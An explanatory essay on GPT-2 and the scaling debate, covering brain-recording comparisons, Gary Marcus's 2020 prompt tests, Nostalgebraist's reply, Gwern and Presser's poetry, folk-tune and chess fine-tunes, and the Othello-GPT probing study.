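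The recordings contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity beforehand matched GPT-2's prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word the patient heard. Surprising words also caused more activity about 400 milliseconds after they began. Replacing each word's fixed list of numbers with GPT-2's own list, which changes with the context, improved the results further. GPT-2's lists produced reliable predictions at 208 electrodes in the left half of the brain, including 71 where the fixed lists had not.

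Goldstein and colleagues provided some of the best support for Alexander's comparison but rejected the conclusion he drew from it. They concluded that brains and GPT-2 both predict words before they arrive. However, they wrote that the brain probably does this by a different method, since a network like GPT-2 is not biologically feasible, and that it probably has other learning goals as well. They also denied that such models can think or understand, writing that "They simply echo the statistics of their input."

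Other evidence comes from comparing many models. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that models better at predicting the next word also better predicted brain activity, and argued that next-word prediction is fundamental to how people process language. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of stories, and took 97 representations of the same text from various language programs. A representation is the set of numbers a program uses internally to stand for a piece of text. They measured how well each representation predicted the brain scans and compared that with three other abilities.

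| Ability of the representation | Correlation with predicting brain activity |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other representations in the set | 0.864 |
| Predicting the representation inside an English-to-German translation program | 0.780 |

The first row is consistent with Schrimpf and colleagues. But by the same reasoning, the last row would suggest that the listeners' brains were translating the stories into German, though none of them spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that a good representation contains many useful features of language, such as parts of speech and topics. Those features help to predict the next word, translate into German and predict brain scans, so all three scores rise together.

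They also compared the layers inside GPT-2 and found that those 60% to 80% of the way through the network matched brain activity best. If brains resemble GPT-2 because both predict words, the best match should have been the last layer, which is the best at predicting the next word. In the smallest GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing about the brain that the ninth did not. But the scanner took only one picture every two seconds, long enough for a speaker to say five or six words, so it could have missed a brief prediction of a single word.

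Goldstein and colleagues' electrodes were much faster, but Antonello and Huth doubted that those recordings settled the matter either. In one sentence from the podcast, a man sets up a camera and throws down some cookies "to try to entice the", and GPT-2 gives "monkeys" a probability of 82%. A listener following a story about monkeys already has monkeys in mind, so her brain activity could contain information about the coming word even if her brain isn't predicting it. Goldstein and colleagues ruled out some simple versions of this objection, for example by removing information about the previous word, but ruling out the influence of everything a listener remembers from the story is much harder.

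Recent reviews have not settled the disagreement. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, how surprising a word is reliably predicts the brain's response to it, and even simple models that count short runs of words can measure surprise well enough. This is good evidence that expectations affect comprehension, but it also means that a program doesn't have to be very sophisticated to match this part of brain activity. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* reports that models that represent a sentence's grammatical structure predict brain activity better, and argues that prediction and structure work together. The findings in both reviews are compatible with a brain that predicts and also uses grammar.

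Antonello and Huth's objection weakens the comparison with the brain more than it weakens the case for scaling. They say studies of this kind don't currently support predictive coding, though their own results aren't evidence against it. If they are right about why GPT-2 matches brain scans, training on next-word prediction gave it features that are useful for many other language tasks. Alexander's case that a larger model would gain more untaught skills depended on something like this being true.

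### Alexander's revised comparison in 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* on Astral Codex Ten. By then, companies also trained models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that this made them more than next-token predictors. Her commenters replied that such training was only a layer on top of a prediction machine. Alexander answered that the commenters had confused the process that shapes a system with what the resulting system does.

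Alexander compared people and AI systems at several levels. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and AI companies design their models to make a profit. Both people and models learn from experience, most powerfully by prediction. That learning produces a world model and methods of reasoning, which run on brain cells in people and on a network's parameters in AI systems. Someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped her brain. In the same way, Alexander argued, a model that learned by predicting tokens need not be thinking about which token comes next.

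His best evidence was a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, which takes fewer dimensions than a separate internal feature for each position and is more precise than a single number that rises with each character. It rotates such curves to compare the count with the length of the line. Training on prediction had produced a method of counting and comparing. This is a narrow case, like that of the small network that learned to add by rotating around a circle, but researchers examined it inside a large commercial model.

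The 2026 post fixes the weakest part of the 2019 argument. Alexander no longer needs GPT-2's layers to behave like the brain's, because he now says the similarity is in how the two systems learn, and calls it "very close (not exact)". GPT-2's lack of downward predictions doesn't count against that claim. The dispute over brain scans also matters less, although he still relies on the theory that brains learn by predicting sensory input.

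The revised comparison also gives less direct support to scaling. If training can produce many different internal methods, we can't tell just from the fact that a system learned by prediction which methods a larger version will find, or whether it will find the ones people use. Alexander accepted that human and AI algorithms would differ, and that some differences could be important, depending on what each system had learned to predict. He hoped to address the difference between tokens and sense data later, in a longer set of answers.

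## Gary Marcus's January 2020 tests of GPT-2

Alexander's comparison with the brain assumes that a mind can learn almost everything it needs by predicting its input. Gary Marcus had argued against such assumptions since the 1990s, and in January 2020 he used GPT-2 to test this one in an essay for The Gradient. He mentioned Alexander's post on general intelligence as a sign of GPT-2's popularity, but he called it a podcast and misspelled the blog's name as "StatStarCodex".

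### Nativism, empiricism and GPT-2

Marcus began with an old dispute in philosophy between nativists and empiricists. Nativists, including Marcus, think that minds start with a lot of built-in structure. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, argued that children are born unconsciously knowing that sentences have a branching structure, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that people start with some basic ideas about physical objects. Empiricists, who often trace their view to John Locke, think that minds get nearly all their knowledge and structure from experience.

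GPT-2 is about as close to Locke's blank slate as engineers have come. OpenAI did not build in any knowledge of nouns, space, time or objects. Marcus granted that nothing is completely blank, since people had chosen the network's design and learning procedure. But if such a program could converse and reason, it would cast serious doubt on nativism and on the idea that thought requires sentence-like structures. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that "thought vectors", lists of numbers standing for thoughts, would give computers common sense.

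Success on the test would have shown that built-in structure wasn't necessary, but failure is less conclusive. It could mean that learning is not enough, or only that GPT-2 had learned too little from its training text. Marcus allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that empiricism had failed "so far".

GPT-2 had only text to learn from, while Locke's learner can see and touch things. Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 on these grounds, because anyone can understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes for sale without a picture. But those readers have seen babies and shoes. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gave a better answer by pointing out that blind children develop rich models of the world, though they still have touch and hearing, which GPT-2 lacked.

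### The prompts and GPT-2's answers

Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency, its ability to stay on a topic and its tolerance of typing errors. GPT-2 also did well on his first prompts. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it chose suitable languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. It did badly on other prompts. The table gives five of these, including two that Alexander typed out in his 2022 post *My Bet*.

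| Subject | Prompt | A sensible continuation | GPT-2's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | The speaker puts two trophies on a table and adds one more, so "the total number is" | Three | "five trophies" |
| Cause and effect | "A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out leaving roughly" | An empty bottle | "6-8 drops of beer" |
| Everyday danger | "If you drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle full you will probably" | Die | "get sick of it fast" |
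| Places and languages | "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" | Greek | "Creole" |
| Reasoning | "Every person in the town of Springfield loves Susan. Peter lives in Springfield. Therefore" | Peter loves Susan | "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight" |

GPT-2 also gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. Marcus had posted about this kind of failure in October 2019, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed it as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus therefore tried questions without arithmetic. When the speaker had left some keys in a pub and gone home, GPT-2's answer for where the keys were was "on that old genie in a little tower in England". When the speaker had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, its answer was "at my mom's house".

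GPT-2 did no better on the reasoning prompts. On a second run of the Springfield prompt, it generated the conclusion that Peter had no love for Susan, which contradicts the premises. When Marcus gave it the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it generated the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which is true but only repeats the first premise.

### How often did GPT-2 fail?

Marcus did not report how many prompts he tried, how many times he ran each one or how he chose which answers to print. He showed three continuations of one prompt, two of the Springfield prompt and one of most others. He wrote that the answers "vary wildly" from trial to trial on essentially every question he examined, and he got the same sorts of results from a second website running GPT-2.

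Readers therefore can't tell how many good answers Marcus left out, or calculate a failure rate from the examples. Marcus himself complained about selection that favored GPT-2. He noted that for every answer *The Economist* printed in its interview with GPT-2, it had left out four that were less coherent or less funny.

Marcus's best evidence of how often GPT-2 failed was a pilot benchmark, on which it answered about 20.6% of the questions correctly. He had presented the benchmark a month before the essay in *Deep Understanding*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (Marcus, 2019). The essay doesn't give the number of questions or the score that guessing would earn, so the figure is hard to interpret, but it does suggest that the failures he printed weren't unusual. He also cited two systematic studies by other researchers that found reasoning in such models unreliable.

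### From wrong answers to missing representations

Marcus noticed that GPT-2's wrong answers were often of the right type, such as a number for the trophies and a place for the clothes. Ordinary statistics about text can show that "the total number is" usually comes before a number, but a reader has to follow what happened to pick the right one.

Marcus believes that people do this with a cognitive model, an internal record of the people and things in a situation that they update as they learn more. Someone who hears that two books are on a shelf, and then hears about another, updates her model from two books to three. The trophy prompt has the same structure, and a system that kept such a record would have answered "three". Marcus concluded from the dry-cleaning failure that GPT-2 has "no representation of the properties of individual entities as they evolve over time".

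The evidence doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. A wrong answer shows only that GPT-2 did not use an accurate record on that occasion. It might have had no record, a poor one, or one that had little influence on the story. Marcus also pointed out that GPT-2 has no explicit component for tracking things, but training can produce a method that nobody designed, as when a small network learned to add by rotating around a circle.

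Marcus also had an answer to this, although he was discussing game-playing programs. DeepMind had trained a program to play the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Marcus thought this inability to cope with small changes undermined any strong claim that such a program had a model of the game, even if its internal states resembled one.

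Marcus also disagreed with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand words they did not predict. Shakespeare's first audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they knew what he meant. This is a good objection to the idea that understanding a sentence consists of predicting it, but it doesn't refute Sutskever, who could say that a program needs understanding to predict that well.

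### Marcus's remedy

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus called for systems that combine learning with a large store of general knowledge, methods of reasoning and cognitive models. To make that possible, he wanted to join neural networks to symbol manipulation, the use of rules with variables that ordinary computer programs rely on. For example, the rule y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried.

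A small experiment from his work in the 1990s shows why he thought that neural networks needed help. The researcher trains a simple network on four binary numbers:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 0010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1000 | 1000 |
| 1010 | 1010 |

People quickly see that the rule is to copy the input. But when the researcher enters 1111, the network typically answers 1110. All the training numbers end in 0, so the network has learned to end every answer in 0. Because the last input is always 0 during training, its connections contribute nothing to the result and training never adjusts them. Adding layers did not help. By contrast, Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" could recognise the same pattern in new syllables.

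The best demonstration Marcus could offer of rich knowledge and reasoning was Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense in a form that computers can use. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after its programmers had translated the story into formal logic by hand. Marcus found that disappointing, and he said a system that could build such a formal model from a plot summary by itself would be a major step forward.

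Marcus also cited successful hybrids, including AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves. But he had rejected other researchers' use of games as evidence for learning without built-in knowledge, arguing that Go is a closed world and common sense is open-ended. By that standard, AlphaGo is weak evidence for hybrids too. Google Search, another of his examples, has to deal with open-ended questions, but Marcus knew of no detailed public account of how much its symbolic parts contribute. So in early 2020, nobody had shown that a hybrid could do what GPT-2 had failed to do.

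Marcus predicted that without detailed internal models of the world, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2" and get some things right without understanding them. He didn't expect more text to fix this. Google had just trained a chatbot called Meena on 341 gigabytes of text, over eight times as much as GPT-2, and in one conversation Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite and least favourite band. Marcus compared expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text to "waiting for a miracle". His view directly contradicts the strong form of the scaling hypothesis.

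### Nostalgebraist and the grammar that GPT-2 learned

Nostalgebraist had read Marcus's early work as a teenager and admired it. In 2019, shortly before the Gradient essay, the blogger wrote an irritated and rather sweary post about what had become of Marcus and his field. The post responded to a September article in which Marcus said deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, which is how a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and the way they are joined.

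Marcus's early case against neural networks was mostly about the regularities of language. Psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s argued over whether networks could explain how children learn the English past tense. A child who says "eated" is applying the regular rule to an irregular verb. The networks of the time made stranger errors, such as "ated", which adds the regular ending to the irregular form "ate". Marcus and Steven Pinker proposed that children use a rule for regular verbs and something like a neural network to remember the irregular ones.

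In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus surveyed 21 network models of the past tense and found that the best ones had some way to apply a rule to any verb, even if their builders hadn't intended it. He complained that people took him for an enemy of neural networks. He said he opposed only one type, which had very little built-in structure, and he urged researchers to ask which design features made a network succeed.

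Nostalgebraist agreed with all of this and thought GPT-2 was the evidence Marcus had wanted in 2001. GPT-2 can do things that computers could not do then. It makes its nouns and verbs agree, gets irregular verbs right and stacks up long clauses correctly. After fine-tuning on some of Vladimir Nabokov's books, it also wrote passages that Nostalgebraist thought would be good even coming from Nabokov.

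Nostalgebraist then argued that if writing like this requires compositionality, GPT-2's network must have it in some form, even if no one can see it in the design. If it doesn't, a machine can do a huge part of language without something that linguists consider essential. Either would be an important discovery, and Nostalgebraist asked why psycholinguists were arguing about the right path to AI instead of studying GPT-2. Nostalgebraist conceded that GPT-2's results were equivocal on the wug test, in which children hear an invented word such as "wug" and have to produce its plural.

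The argument works well for grammar and less well for meaning. GPT-2 works only with words and has no contact with the things they refer to, so a well-formed sentence about trophies doesn't show that it can connect the sentence to a situation with three trophies in it. Marcus's prompts tested whether it could. The two sides were to some extent discussing different abilities, and GPT-2 was much better at forming sentences than at connecting them to situations.

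A nativist can also reply that children learn grammar from much less language than GPT-2 did. Marcus equated Meena's 341 gigabytes of training text with about 341,000 books, and by that measure GPT-2's would equal about 40,000 books. GPT-2 shows that a program without a built-in grammar can learn grammar from text, but it doesn't show that children learn it without one.

About a year later, Nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and withdrew parts of it. The blogger still believed that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that scholars were neglecting it, but no longer thought the transformer, GPT-2's type of network, was specially suited to language. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 had made it more plausible that an older type of network could do as well with much more data and computing power. The papers also suggested that transformers behaved much the same way with images, video and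 mathematics.

Nostalgebraist also admitted to exaggerating the similarity between modern networks and what Marcus had called for in 2001. Marcus had wanted researchers to build in a lot of human knowledge, which the designers of transformers hadn't done. Nostalgebraist had blurred the difference partly because the irony was appealing. The review was harsher about Marcus in one respect, since Nostalgebraist now expected him to keep rejecting systems like GPT-2 no matter what they proved able to do.

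The corrections largely rebut the charge that Marcus had forgotten his own argument. But they also make GPT-2's success harder for nativists to explain, because a network without the linguistic structure Marcus recommended had learned most of English grammar. If transformers had contained that structure, their success would have supported his view.

### What a failed prompt can show

GPT-2 only continued the text Marcus gave it, without any instruction to answer his questions correctly. When he gave it "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", it continued with "Spanish". Alexander defended this completion in *My Bet*, arguing that people from New Jersey don't usually tell other Americans that they are fluent in English.

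The same defence applies to Cleveland, for which GPT-2 also chose Spanish. It arguably applies to Hamburg too, since a German writing in English might well mention her fluent English. Marcus tried five smaller places and counted only the Spanish city of Figueres as a success, but of the other four, GPT-2 was clearly wrong about the facts only for Mykonos. The trophy answer is harder to excuse, because few writers of any kind of text would add one trophy to two and get five.

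A single wrong answer can also be bad luck, because the website picked each word partly at random. Suppose GPT-2 gave "three" a probability of 40% and divided the other 60% among many wrong numbers. "Three" would be by far the most likely answer, but six users in ten would still see a wrong one. To measure GPT-2's ability, a tester would need to look at the probabilities or run the prompt many times. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt would also help, which Marcus didn't do.

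Marcus's best reply is that a system with the right concept would not fail so erratically. He called GPT-2's intelligence "pointillistic", meaning that it works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. A person who knows that two and one make three doesn't answer five on the next attempt, or lose the ability when the question is about cookies instead of trophies.

Random word choice doesn't fully answer this, because it would hardly have mattered if GPT-2 had put nearly all its probability on "three". GPT-2 may have spread its probability because it couldn't do the sum, or because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of text it was continuing. A joke, a short story and a school exercise could each treat the trophies differently. A prompt that is obviously an exercise would help to separate the two explanations, because the answers should then be more consistent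 if GPT-2 can do the sum.

One of Marcus's prompts came close to this. It stated that a man is from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, then asked for the language he most likely speaks. In three runs GPT-2 answered "Greek", "Latin" and "Coptic Arabic", though the prompt left little doubt that it called for the language of Greece. Three runs are very few, but they are better evidence for Marcus than the single answers, and they make it likely that GPT-2 was unreliable on such facts.

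Marcus's GPT-2 tests are much weaker evidence about larger models. If wrong answers suggest that a concept is missing, right answers to the same questions should count at least somewhat in favour of its presence, and a version of GPT-3 later got many of these questions right. In a reply that Alexander quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer to any given question had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. His position is reasonable if the larger model's remaining failures are as erratic as GPT-2's, but harder to defend if they are rare or occur mainly on questions that are more difficult for everyone.

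## GPT-2 trained to write poems, tunes and chess moves

Marcus tested GPT-2 as OpenAI had released it, using prompts in ordinary English. Between March 2019 and January 2020, Gwern Branwen and his collaborator Shawn Presser fine-tuned copies of it on poems, folk tunes and chess games to see what else it could learn. Alexander followed the experiments closely because they bore on his claim that GPT-2 was more than an essay generator, that it was a general pattern-recogniser whose input and output happened to be text.

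### How to turn a problem into text

GPT-2's tokens can stand for anything, and nothing in its design is specific to English sentences. To apply it to a new kind of problem, someone has to find a notation in which the answer follows the question, collect many examples, and fine-tune the network on them. Chess players already record their games as lists of moves, so the network can be given the moves so far and predict the next one.

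The text also has to be short, because GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at once. A digital recording of a piece of music runs to hundreds of thousands or millions of symbols. Gwern could use GPT-2 for folk music only because folk musicians write tunes down in a very compact notation.

Notation also usually leaves something out. English spelling doesn't reliably show which words rhyme, and a list of chess moves doesn't show the board. A program that learns only from the text has to work out the missing part or do without it.

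### Gwern's poetry model

Gwern used a collection of about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, his account of the work, describes how he trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, for 72 hours on an ordinary graphics card. (The text file happened to be 117 megabytes, but the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

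After the first hour or two, the average loss was about 3.6, and by the end it was about 2. Gwern's software measured loss with natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms used earlier. A loss of 3.6 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−3.6, or a little under 3%. A loss of 2 corresponds to about 14%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 16 hours. Gwern took the lack of further progress as a sign that the network was too small to capture everything in the poems.

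Gwern trained two versions. One was trained on the poems alone, and the other on the same poems with a number before each line identifying the book it came from. A user could then request verse like Alexander Pope's by supplying the number for a book of his poems. Without a prompt, the second version generated a book number and then poetry to match it. To save work, Gwern would give the model some of Pope's verse without a number, see which number it assigned, and use that number in his real prompts.

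Alexander had tried and failed to get verse from the standard GPT-2. He had assumed that a program that had never heard sound could not learn rhythm from strings of letters. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), he wrote that he had been wrong and that GPT-2 "just didn't have enough training data." The retrained model could write a long passage of unrhymed iambic pentameter about the Trojan War, with almost every line in the right metre.

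Rhyme was harder. Gwern prompted GPT-2 with several passages by Pope, who wrote in rhyming couplets. Each time, the model produced one good couplet and then got worse. In one example, the next few lines kept roughly to the metre without rhyming, the lines after that were of almost random length, and the last contained the invented word "Wholubil". When Alexander asked his readers why, one suggested that the errors compound. A line that is slightly unlike Pope becomes part of the text that GPT-2 continues from, so the next line is even less like Pope. This fits how the program works, since it can't go back and revise a bad line.

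The improvement from prose-trained GPT-2 to Gwern's version supports Alexander's view that an apparent limit can be a lack of practice. It doesn't show that a larger network was needed, because Gwern used the smallest one. He did get better poems from the 345-million-parameter model in May 2019. But in October, Presser marked where books and stanzas began in the Gutenberg text, and Gwern thought the small model trained on this cleaned text was competitive with the larger one. So in this case, cleaning the data helped about as much as tripling the number of parameters.

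### Did people choose the good poems?

A person had selected most of the verse that readers saw. Gwern posted 1,000 unprompted samples from each version, and Alexander picked out the ones he liked, such as a quatrain that begins "Fair is the Lake, and bright the wood". He also printed some failures, including a poem that repeats a line about the Emperor Wu two dozen times, changing only whether he is "majestical" or "rapacious". Gwern acknowledged that this selection gives a machine an advantage, since it can generate endless drafts for someone to choose from.

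Some good lines also came from real poets. One of Gwern's selected samples opens with the first three lines of Christina Rossetti's "Song" ("When I am dead, my dearest"), almost exactly as she wrote them, then diverges from her poem.

Readers are also lenient with poetry. One of Alexander's commenters called it the easiest kind of text to generate, because people don't expect a poem to be clear or even consistent. Alexander tested whether readers would be too harsh on human verse they thought was machine-written by slipping nine lines of Tennyson's "Ulysses" in among GPT-2's verse. He admitted that if he hadn't known the source, he would have skimmed the lines and assumed they contained several mistakes, such as the use of "gloom" as a verb. At least one reader mistook the lines for GPT-2's.

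Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink (2021) ran a controlled test in *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They gave GPT-2 the opening lines of human poems and had it write several continuations of each. In one condition they used the best continuation, and in the other they picked one at random. Across two experiments, they showed 830 participants a GPT-2 poem beside a human one and paid them for correctly identifying which was which. Participants could not reliably detect the hand-picked poems, but they could detect the randomly chosen ones. They also slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not the researchers had told them which poems came from a machine.

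This suggests that GPT-2 could sometimes write a passable poem, but that a person had to pick out the passable ones. Anyone who saw only the selected poems would have overestimated the program.

Later models needed less help. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT imitate ten well-known poets and used the first poems it produced. Their 1,634 participants correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or a machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Porter and Machery think that people found the machine's poems easier to follow and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Alexander had nearly made the same mistake with Tennyson. But most of the participants were not experts on poetry, so the result is better evidence of what ordinary readers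 notice than of how good the poems were.

### Folk tunes in ABC notation

In autumn 2019 Gwern turned to folk music. Musicians who share tunes online often use ABC notation, which represents notes as letters. "G2" is the note G held for two units of time, a vertical line ends a bar, and a few lines at the top give the title, metre and key. Most tunes fit easily within GPT-2's input, so the program can use the whole tune so far when it generates the next note.

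*GPT-2 Folk Music* describes several rounds of training, again with the 117-million-parameter model. The first used 48,064 tunes from the website The Session. Gwern and Presser later added pieces from a second site, which gave them 205,304 different tunes. Gwern was pleased with the results. He thought GPT-2 was better than an older type of network at repeating a theme with variations and at bringing a tune to a proper ending.

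Copying was a constant worry. When Gwern trained GPT-2 on The Session for long enough, the loss fell below 0.09, but the tunes it generated overlapped heavily with the training data, so he went back to a version with a loss of about 0.13. The usual check for memorisation would have missed the problem, because the model's predictions were still improving on tunes it had not seen. This may be partly because The Session often has several versions of the same tune, so a model that has memorised one version will do well on another.

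Bob Sturm, who had worked on the earlier folk-music network, examined an early set of GPT-2's tunes in *Machine Folk from GPT-2!*. He drew five random line numbers from Gwern's file and analysed the tune nearest to each, rather than looking for good ones.

| Title given by GPT-2 | Sturm's judgment |
|---|---|
| "Money In Both Pockets" | Plausible but boring, with too much repetition |
| "Breakfast Epiphanies" | Interesting start, but the second part makes little sense |
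| "Shoe The Donkey" | A good, coherent polka |
| "The Victory" | Mostly aimless first part, better second part |
| The fifth tune | A total failure, with the wrong number of beats in all but one bar |

Sturm considered two of the five tunes plausible. GPT-2 had copied all the titles from its training data, but he found little copying in the music. Five tunes is a small sample, and Gwern's later versions were better. Still, a random sample gives a much fairer idea of GPT-2's typical work than a list of favourites.

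The music experiment also showed that GPT-2 was not equally suited to every kind of text. The model kept inserting stray spaces that made tunes unplayable. Presser suspected that the cause was the tokens, which OpenAI had designed for English words with spaces between them. ABC notation doesn't need spaces, so Gwern deleted them all, and the errors stopped. He concluded that what GPT-2 had learned from English was "largely useless" for music, and that a smaller network with its own set of tokens would probably have done just as well.

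### The chess match

In December 2019, Alexander asked Gwern whether GPT-2 could learn chess from written games. Gwern passed the idea to Presser, who had a working program within a week. Presser trained the full-size GPT-2 on a database of more than three million games for 24 hours, using 140 of Google's machine-learning chips. The players all had chess ratings above 2000 on the standard Elo scale, a level that few amateurs reach.

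Each game in the training data began with its result and the players' ratings. When someone played against the program, Presser started its input with high ratings for both sides and a win for Black. GPT-2 predicts how a game will go and has no separate goal of winning, so this prompted it to continue the game as one between two strong players.

After an hour of training, GPT-2 played standard openings but produced an illegal move around move 11. After a day it could reach move 14. Presser then had the program compare the probabilities of legal moves only, which let it play into the endgame. It still began to blunder around move 13 in every game, and he suspected it was losing track of the board.

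Alexander played White against GPT-2 and reported the game on Slate Star Codex on January 6, 2020. He plays chess only once every couple of years, and the board was made of typed characters that were hard to read. He won in 26 moves. A commenter called ggreer ran the game through a chess engine and found that it had been close until GPT-2 lost its queen on moves 13 and 14. The table shows how it lost the queen. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8; White's king, for example, starts on e1.

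| Move | White (Alexander) | Black (GPT-2) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pawn takes pawn on c5 | Queen to a5 | Black's queen attacks the pawn on c5. It also lines up with White's king on e1, with only a knight on c3 in the way. |
| 8 | Bishop to d3 | Queen takes c5 | Black wins back the pawn. |
| 11 | Castles | Bishop to g4 | White's king moves from e1 to g1. Black's bishop attacks White's queen on d1. |
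| 12 | Queen to e1 | Knight to d7 | White's queen now stands where the king used to be. |
| 13 | Knight from c3 to e4 | Queen to a5 | White's knight attacks the black queen and opens the diagonal from e1 to a5. Black's queen moves onto that diagonal. |
| 14 | Queen takes queen | Pawn to c5 | White wins a queen for nothing. |

GPT-2 moved its queen to a5 twice. The first time, on move 7, this was sensible. On move 13 the queen had to move, and b6 would have been safe, but a5 put it directly in the path of White's queen. According to ggreer, a black queen on a5 often gives check, because White's king is often still on e1. Alexander added that his clumsy opening happened to resemble a standard one called the Indian Game, and GPT-2 responded with moves that would have been good against the real one. By move 13, White had a queen on e1 instead of a king, so the usual reply was disastrous.

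That explanation fits the moves well, but it is a guess about what happened inside the network. Another commenter pointed out that a program trained to predict games might play badly against a bad player, because a blunder by White suggests that both players are beginners. The high ratings Presser put at the start of the input should have countered this, but Alexander's twelve moves of weak play may have had more influence.

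The game seems to fit Marcus's description of GPT-2 as "pointillistic". GPT-2 played like someone who had read a lot of chess books, but only until the position stopped resembling the ones in the books. Alexander acknowledged this. He declined to guess how far pattern-matching could go, but said a program would have to be better at it than GPT-2.

Gwern blamed the notation. Most chess programs receive the current position at every move, while GPT-2 had to reconstruct it from the list of moves each time. He suggested training on pairs of positions and moves instead. A commenter objected that a typical game has about 70 moves, counting both sides, so the whole list should fit into GPT-2's input. Even if the list fit, GPT-2 still had to work out the position and choose a good move in a single pass through its layers, and Gwern doubted that it had enough layers to do both late in a game.

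### Three copies of one design

Alexander ended his post by saying he still didn't know how impressed people should be that "the same AI" could write poems, compose music and play chess, though no one had designed it for those tasks.

"The same AI" can mean one trained model, with one set of parameters, that has many skills, or one design that will learn many skills if people train a new copy for each. Gwern and Presser's results are examples of the second.

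| | Poems | Folk tunes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 117 million | 1.5 billion |
| Fine-tuning data | About 3 million lines | 205,304 tunes | More than 3 million games |
| What the notation left out | How words sound | Little that matters for a tune | The position of the pieces |
| Typical failure | Loses the rhyme, then the grammar | Aimless or miscounted tunes | Blunders once play leaves familiar openings |

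None of these copies of GPT-2 could use what another had learned. A person who takes up chess can still write a poem, and can also explain why she moved her queen. Presser's copy had been training only on lists of moves, and nobody designed it to do either. The definition of general intelligence used so far is about one system learning many tasks. By that definition, the skills GPT-2 picked up from its original training are better evidence than the poems, tunes and chess because one model had all of them, though they were weaker.

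The experiments do support the narrower claim that one design can learn verse, music and chess. This matters to the scaling hypothesis because engineers may then not need to invent a new kind of network for each ability. The Interweave Consulting blogger had predicted that they would. But each copy of GPT-2 needed hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. As another of Alexander's commenters complained, a person who has heard the rules of chess for five minutes makes fewer illegal moves than GPT-2 did.

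A commenter asked how much worse the chess program would have been if Presser had trained the same network from scratch on chess alone. If it would have played just as well, then GPT-2's earlier training on English had contributed nothing and the skill came from the network's design. Gwern's verdict on the music suggests the design mattered more there too. Poetry is different, since a model that already knows English vocabulary and grammar has a head start. Researchers later ran a similar experiment on board games.

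### Does a program that predicts moves build a board?

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players place black and white discs on a grid, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. Every legal move must flip at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours of the discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

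Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as GPT-2, from scratch on 20 million Othello games. Each game was a list of random legal moves, recorded as squares. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorized games, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate on games that began with that move was only 0.02%.

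The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As the network processes a list of moves, each layer produces a set of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a separate small program, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of them wrong when it was given numbers from an untrained network, so the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

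But a probe could find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should fit the altered position rather than the real one. Judged by the rules for the altered position, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked about as well for positions that can't occur in any legal game, which the network could not have seen in training.

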